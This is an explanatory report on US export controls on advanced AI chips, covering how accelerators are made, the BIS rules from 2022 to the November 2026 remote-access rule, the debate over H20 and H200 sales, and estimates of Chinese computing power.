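# Export controls on advanced AI chips, and the prospects for chips and chip factories outside the United States

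## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. States have long used them for weapons and nuclear equipment. Since 2022 the United States has also applied them to the most powerful AI accelerators and to the machines used to make them. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei do the same job.

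No country makes an advanced accelerator alone. A typical Nvidia chip is designed in California. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip using machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. The memory comes mostly from South Korean companies, and another Taiwanese plant joins it to the processor. A government that wants to keep the finished product from someone can act at any of these steps. Replacing the product is much harder, because a country has to replace every step.

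### Design and fabrication

Engineers describe in code what a circuit should do, and electronic design automation software turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate this software together with Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say the United States and its partners have a monopoly on design software, advanced chipmaking equipment and key materials. Those partners include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, so Washington can use the monopoly fully only while they cooperate.

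The leading designers of accelerators are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, all American. Google has long developed its TPU with Broadcom, and Amazon gets outside help on its Trainium chips from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Sales figures are a poor way to compare these companies because Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, but purchases of high-bandwidth memory allow a rough comparison. Nvidia's share of global consumption of this memory rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

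None of the four manufactures its own accelerators. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, and it is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter.

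Both counts include cheap chips for cars and televisions, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of advanced-node production. It does have competitors at the most advanced node, as Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung was still struggling that autumn to raise its 2 nm yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

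Factories build chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a thin film of material, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, clean and measure the result, then start on the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron make much of the equipment for depositing, etching and measuring. Printing the patterns depends on one Dutch company, ASML.

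### How lithography prints a pattern

Lithography works somewhat like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the image instead of enlarging it. Light carries the pattern of one chip layer from a mask, a plate several times larger than the chip, through optics that focus it onto a wafer. The wafer is coated with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. A developer fluid washes away part of the film, and etching then cuts the remaining pattern into the material below.

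How fine a line one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

w = k × λ / NA

Here w is the width of the narrowest line in a regular pattern of lines and gaps, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k covers everything else that engineers can tune, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. At a realistic k of 0.3, their narrowest line is about 43 nm wide. EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At the same k, and with the NA of 0.33 common in today's machines, their narrowest line is about 12 nm wide.

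EUV's shorter wavelength makes the machines much harder to build. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin. Because air and glass absorb this light, it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. ASML is the only company that has made a commercial EUV machine, and no Chinese factory has been able to buy one. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

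Node names no longer match any measurement on the chip. The narrowest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process are roughly 20 nm wide, which is still less than half the minimum width that a single DUV exposure can print. Chipmakers get around this limit with multipatterning. In the simplest version, they split the pattern for one layer between two masks, print and etch the first half, then coat the wafer again and print the second half into the gaps. In other versions, they deposit thin walls along the sides of printed lines and use the walls as a finer stencil. The method has been commercially successful, and TSMC started 7 nm production with it in 2018, before bringing EUV into large-scale use. Factories without EUV run into problems when they try to go beyond 7 nm.

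One drawback is that every extra pass takes time, because it adds another round of coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and measurement. If a layer takes four exposures instead of one, a fixed set of machines finishes about a quarter as many of those layers per hour, so the factory has to buy more equipment or ship fewer wafers.

Using more than one pattern per layer also lowers yield, the share of chips that work. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the first, and a slight shift can join two wires that should be separate. Each additional step is also another chance for a particle or an uneven etch to ruin a chip. Suppose, for illustration, that each critical step leaves 99.5% of chips unharmed. After 40 such steps, 82% of the chips survive, and after 120, 55% do.

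Accelerators suffer from this more than other chips because they are so big. A standard estimate of yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die, the single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of one square centimetre yields about 90%. The die of Nvidia's H100 accelerator covers a little over eight square centimetres, and the formula gives 44%. Double the defect density and the phone chip still yields 82%, but the large die drops to 20%. Designers soften the blow by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so real yields of usable accelerators are higher than the formula implies. Still, a modest lag in process quality costs a maker of AI chips far more than it costs a maker of phone chips.

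### Memory, packaging and the data centre

Ordinary memory cannot deliver data to an AI processor fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking thin memory dies, with vertical wires running through the silicon, and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

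Chipmakers use advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The leading method is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, which sits on a base that connects to the rest of the computer.

The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made. Nvidia's B300, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. A million good dies are enough for 500,000 B300s, which would also need four million stacks. If only two million stacks are available, the industry can finish 250,000 accelerators. Half of the dies would then stay in storage, and adding lithography machines would not increase output.

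Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phone and computer makers took most of the other dies, so an accelerator designer that ran short could outbid them. Packaging and HBM had few other customers to outbid, so easing those shortages required new capacity. Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory became the tighter one as TSMC expanded. Epoch AI calculated that by the end of 2025 HBM made up 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components, and logic dies only 13%.

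Capacity can grow quickly when there is money to build it. According to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, and by March 2026 it had raised its target to 125,000. Demand has grown just as fast. In July, TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei still described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September 2026, the shortage had spread to dies made on TSMC's two newest nodes (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and reports that customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

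With every supplier sold out, export controls partly determine who gets the chips and components, as well as how many are made. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. American rules then blocked those sales, and American chip designers bought the supply instead. A shortage of HBM now threatens Chinese chipmakers. Goujon and colleagues expect China's output of accelerators to depend on how much HBM it can make at home, even if its factories produce plenty of dies.

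The last stage is the data centre. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the accelerators on boards and fill racks with them, and fast network links connect thousands of racks into one cluster. The owner can rent the cluster to a customer in another country. Because that customer uses the chips without importing them, a law that controls only shipments does not cover the arrangement.

### How American law applies to a Taiwanese chip or a Dutch machine

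An export licence is a government's permission for a particular exporter to send a specified item to a specified recipient, often for a specified use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Most American exports don't need a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. For some combinations of item and destination, its regulations set a presumption of denial, which means BIS will probably refuse the application.

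American export regulations apply straightforwardly to chips shipped from California. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some foreign-made items, such as an Nvidia accelerator that travels from Taiwan to China without entering American territory, or a chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC manufactures, which has no American owner at any stage. An item must meet two conditions to fall under the rule. First, it must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, the type of item, its destination or a company receiving it must be named in the regulations.

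Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because its designers used American software and the foundry used American machines for deposition, etching and measurement. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make a restricted chip for a restricted Chinese customer, even though the factory, the seller and the buyer are all outside the United States. American authorities have no enforcement powers in Taiwan, but they can fine a company, prosecute it or cut it off from American technology. A foundry that lost American software, spare parts and customers could not stay in the leading-edge chip business, so the threat is usually enough to make it comply.

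A lithography machine from the Netherlands can fall under the same rule if American technology went into making it. A companion provision, the de minimis rule, covers foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value. ASML is exposed to both rules, partly because in 2013 it bought Cymer, the Californian company that makes its light sources. So far Washington has mostly preferred to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own toolmakers under their own laws. Goujon and colleagues describe a bill before Congress in 2026, the MATCH Act, that would use American jurisdiction to force such restrictions. The legal power is broad, but using it against an ally is politically harder than using it against an American exporter.

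### How many chips a training run takes

Training a leading model means carrying out an enormous number of additions and multiplications on one cluster within a few months. The number of accelerators it takes is

N = C / (F × u × t)

where C is the total number of operations in the run, F is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, u is the share of that peak the run really uses, and t is the time in seconds. Take a run of 5×10²⁶ operations that has to finish in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, used at 40%. Each chip completes 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 operations, or about 3.1×10²¹, and the run needs about 161,000 chips. The peak speed in this example is close to that of an H100, so the answer is also roughly the number of H100-equivalents, a common unit for adding up different chips.

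A country or company has reached training scale when it can do this on a single cluster, which requires at least tens of thousands of accelerators. The least certain term in the formula is u. Processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from one another, and when a chip fails, the run may have to restart from a saved point. If u falls from 40% to 25%, the same run needs about 257,000 chips. An accelerator with a high peak speed but slow memory or weak network links can therefore be much less useful for training than its specification suggests. The formula also leaves out the chips a developer needs for experiments and serving users.

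### What "blocking" could mean

Blocking a country's AI with export controls could mean any of three outcomes, and the formula helps distinguish them.

The strictest case is no access, where the country's developers cannot buy, rent or make enough accelerators to train a serious model. Controls would have to close every route, including smuggling, foreign data centres and domestic factories.

A weaker outcome is that developers have accelerators, but too few for the largest runs. With 50,000 of the chips in the example, a company could carry out about 1.6×10²⁶ operations in 90 days, just under a third of the full run. It could still build good models, particularly with more efficient methods, but a competitor with three times the chips could use the same methods on a larger run. China is in roughly this position, according to Goujon and colleagues. They write that American restrictions hold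 its total AI computing power well below the American level, and that its leading developers call this shortage a main constraint.

The mildest effect is delay and higher cost. The same 50,000 chips would finish the full run in about 289 days instead of 90. A developer might also get all the chips it needs a year late, pay a premium to smuggle them or rent them abroad, or use less efficient processors that need more electricity. These setbacks hurt the developer but don't prevent it from building the model. A long enough delay effectively limits scale, because competitors will have overtaken the model by the time the run finishes. How much a delay matters also depends on how the country imposing it uses the time.

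## The American chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

American controls on AI chips began in late August 2022, when BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China its A100 accelerator or the faster H100, which was about to go on sale. A general rule followed on 7 October and also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. BIS said it wanted to keep China from using American technology for weapons design, military AI and surveillance. The policy behind the rule had a broader aim, which Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described that September. The United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, but he said it now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

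The 2022 rule restricted chips that reached two thresholds, one for speed and one for connections to other chips. BIS measured speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on, and set the threshold at 4,800. The threshold for the links that carry data to other chips was 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had in effect set both thresholds at the level of the A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving 4,992, and has links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

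A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to get under one. It cut the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold it in China as the A800, then did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. Slower links make training less efficient, which lowers u in the formula for the number of chips a run needs, but they don't change F, the peak speed. Engineers can recover some of the lost efficiency by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The H800 was legal to sell and had about three times the peak speed of the banned A100.

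### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped the test of link speed a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, uses two measures:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which manufacturers count as two operations on their data sheets. This is why the formula includes a 2, and it means a chip's TPP is its advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If the chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result, excluding advertised speeds that assume many of the numbers are zero. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of all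 the processor silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries adopted at around 16 nm.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

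An exporter could ship chips that met only the third or fourth condition if it notified BIS and BIS raised no objection within 25 days. The rules consider density because a buyer could otherwise get the computing power of a banned chip by combining several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the limits. The H200 has the same TPP and density because it uses the same die, with more and faster memory. Nvidia also used that die for the H20, its next chip for China, but disabled most of the computing power. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the third condition starts, and its density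 is below the 3.2 at which the fourth starts. Nvidia's smaller L20, also for China, came closer to the density threshold, at 3.14.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Links (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
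| H800 | 989 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The new limits ended sales of the A800 and H800. The H20 was a poor substitute for training. The run that needs 161,000 chips of roughly H100 speed would need more than a million H20s at the same utilisation. But neither TPP nor density includes memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters when a finished model answers users, because the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new piece of text. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 was therefore arguably the better chip for serving a model to a few users at a time.

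The 2023 rule also required licences for exports to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Exporters now needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), wherever that company received the chips.

### Memory, foundries and the whole world

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of a component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A stack needs a licence for China if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, although an exception allows some sales below 3.3. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so it comes to almost 7. The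 limit covered every kind of HBM then in production. Exporters had until 31 December to comply, which helps to explain why Samsung shipped so many stacks to China that month. The limit applies only to loose stacks, and memory already in an accelerator follows the rules for the accelerator, so Nvidia could still send China 96 gigabytes of HBM inside every H20.

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. One dealt with foundries, after TSMC had unwittingly made processor dies that ended up in Huawei accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor die is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer, or an approved packaging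 company vouches that the finished chip has few enough transistors.

The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Until then an exporter could send accelerators to most countries without a licence. The Diffusion Rule required a licence worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while embargoed countries remained shut out. Each of the more than 120 other countries would get a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that smaller orders didn't count against the quota, because a separate exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. The rule also restricted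 exports of the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most powerful closed models. It was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries and to leave fewer places from which chips could be diverted to China.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Chip companies and several allied governments, including EU members in the quota group, objected. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

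### Selling the H20, then the H200

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The restriction also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth, which the 2023 formulas had left out. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

Three months later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump announced the terms, under which the government would take 15% of the revenue. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The question had little practical effect for the time being, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security holes in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

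In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with 6.7 times the H20's TPP, in return for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies comfortably. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify, because its TPP is about 36,000.

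To be approved for export, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must show the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese orders won't leave American customers short. The law firm Pillsbury lists other conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must guard against unauthorised remote use, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch. The testing also gives the US government a way to collect its 25%, because the chips enter the country from Taiwan to be tested, and the president imposed a 25% import tariff on them the same week.

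The volume limit still allows large exports to China. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive 200,000. That is more than enough for the example run of 5×10²⁶ operations, provided one developer could get most of them.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The Diffusion Rule had merged the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China into its own worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it unintentionally allowed sellers to argue that the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, and that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy restricted chips without a licence.

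BIS rejected that reading in guidance it issued a year later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the requirement depends on where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and BIS considers it to have applied continuously since November 2023. There is no public count of the chips exported in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) adds that data centres could keep running and servicing the chips they already had.

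The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad, but those companies could still rent them. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that export regulations do not apply to the sale of computing capacity over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

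The rule on remote access (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually drafts chip rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the wording as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese technology firms.

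The main provision still regulates the movement of chips, not rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers, anywhere in the world, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

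Computing power counts as significant above a total of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would complete around 2.4×10²⁴ operations, half a percent of the example run. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough unlicensed capacity for experiments or a modest service, but far too little to train a leading model. Linked data centres that share work as a unified whole count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how computing power is added up.

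The obligation also applies after delivery. If an operator in Thailand bought accelerators for local customers and later wants to let a Chinese company use them above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for online shops and social media, are excepted.

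Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". The threat is odd if renting out computing power was legal before, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. It still poses a practical risk to operators, because they will want to buy more American chips.

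Under a second provision, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign ones in those markets, as Gayed (2026) points out in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Gayed dates the first monthly reporting cycle to 1 December. The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for countries such as Saudi Arabia.

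Foundries and packaging companies lose some ways to overcome the 2025 presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the quotas and the control on model weights. In the rule, the United States also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule already applies, though companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

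### Subsidiaries of listed companies, and bills in Congress

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to buy American goods that others can buy freely. Huawei has been on it since 2019. Listed companies could still buy through unlisted subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China objected strongly. After Trump met Xi Jinping that October, both sides suspended their latest measures for a year, including new Chinese controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the ownership rule through 9 November 2026, and the rule applies again the next day unless BIS extends the suspension.

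Members of Congress have meanwhile tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would add remote access to the 2018 law on which export controls depend, giving the November rule a firmer legal basis. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same month, would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority in buying scarce accelerators. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in 2025, but the final version left it out. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses.

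### Whether to sell China weaker chips

The reversals over the H20 and H200 come from a disagreement about the effects of selling chips to China. Huang lobbied Trump to allow some direct sales, arguing, in TechSpot's summary, that American companies that compete abroad help to hold back their Chinese rivals. Nvidia's strongest asset is arguably its software, CUDA, which most AI developers have learned to program with. If Chinese developers keep using it, Huawei has fewer customers and fewer programmers to improve its alternative. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same case for the H20 in 2025, saying that Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology. Revenue from China would also pay for Nvidia's research.

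Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese AI developers lack most, so selling them accelerators relieves the one shortage American policy has created. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in a statement on the November rule that the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The H200 is not among the most advanced, because Nvidia was already selling a newer generation when Trump approved it, but a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, and the 50% cap allows a lot of sales.

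The research argument looks weak at the moment. By Gayed's figures, Nvidia had revenue of $215.94 billion in fiscal 2026, although it was shut out of most of its Chinese data-centre business for three quarters of that year. It is also short of components. When memory and packaging are sold out, most accelerators sold to China would come out of other customers' supply, so the sales would add little revenue. Chinese sales would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

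Whether chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products is harder to judge. Dependence takes years of steady supply, and Washington approved, banned, approved and taxed the H20 within two years. A Chinese company that planned around the chip had strong reason to prepare an alternative. Beijing also has its own reasons to build up Huawei, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 even when they were legal. On the other hand, a ban forces programmers to rewrite working software that they would otherwise leave alone.

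Most of the disagreement over H200 sales to China is about what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei could make more accelerators but lacks buyers, each H200 sold there replaces a Chinese chip and slows a competitor with little downside. But an H200 adds to China's total if Huawei already sells everything it can make. Goujon and colleagues expect a shortage of HBM to cap Chinese output, which suggests the second case and makes large H200 sales hard to justify as a way to slow Huawei. The case for selling would improve if Chinese factories overcame that shortage.

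## How Chinese developers kept training under the rules

American controls have left Chinese developers with four sources of computing power: foreign chips that are still legal to buy, chips rented in other countries, smuggled chips, and chips made in China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that these added up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by roughly the end of 2025, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

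| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their revenue. Almost half of that figure comes from about 1.5 million H20s. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so they undervalue the H20, whose strength is its fast memory. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100-equivalents, and Alibaba, Cambricon and several smaller designers made the rest. Those numbers are based on advertised speeds, which the chips may not reach in practice.

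The estimate for rented chips is the weakest. ChinaTalk set a plausible range for each known overseas project, the largest of which is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then added a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects and ran a simulation. The overall range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million comes from adding up the low ends and the high ends of all four estimates. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they would partly cancel out, and a range of about 2.2 million to 4 million would be more reasonable. But this narrower range still assumes that the individual ranges are sound, and the multiplier used for rented chips is a guess.

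There are two rough checks on the total. A companion article also reached about 2.8 million by working backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, though with errors this large, some of that agreement may be luck. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article links to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

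### Owning chips and having access to them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the cumulative computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese companies' share would be a little over one million.

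The two estimates nearly match once they cover the same chips. Epoch AI counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought, and leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and smaller Chinese brands. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8% of the world total. The match is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI. Smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands raise ChinaTalk's share to about 9%, and rented chips raise it to 14%.

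Epoch AI therefore counts a chip in Oracle's Malaysian data centre as belonging to an American company, while ChinaTalk counts it as part of China's supply. Access is the better measure of what Chinese developers can train today. Ownership matters more for judging what Washington could still take away, because the US government can cut off rented chips but cannot recall chips already in China.

The delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad seems to matter little for training. A commenter made this point in response to ChinaTalk, which doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay. The commenter considered Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad a bigger obstacle. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly with one another, but the engineers who started the run can be anywhere. Joining chips in Johor and Beijing into one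 cluster would be impractical, but a single large cluster in Johor avoids the problem. Erich Grunewald, who researches AI chip exports, wrote in 2026 that the largest cluster Oracle and ByteDance share might reach the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300s that summer. That is about 630,000 H100s, enough to finish the example run of 5×10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases

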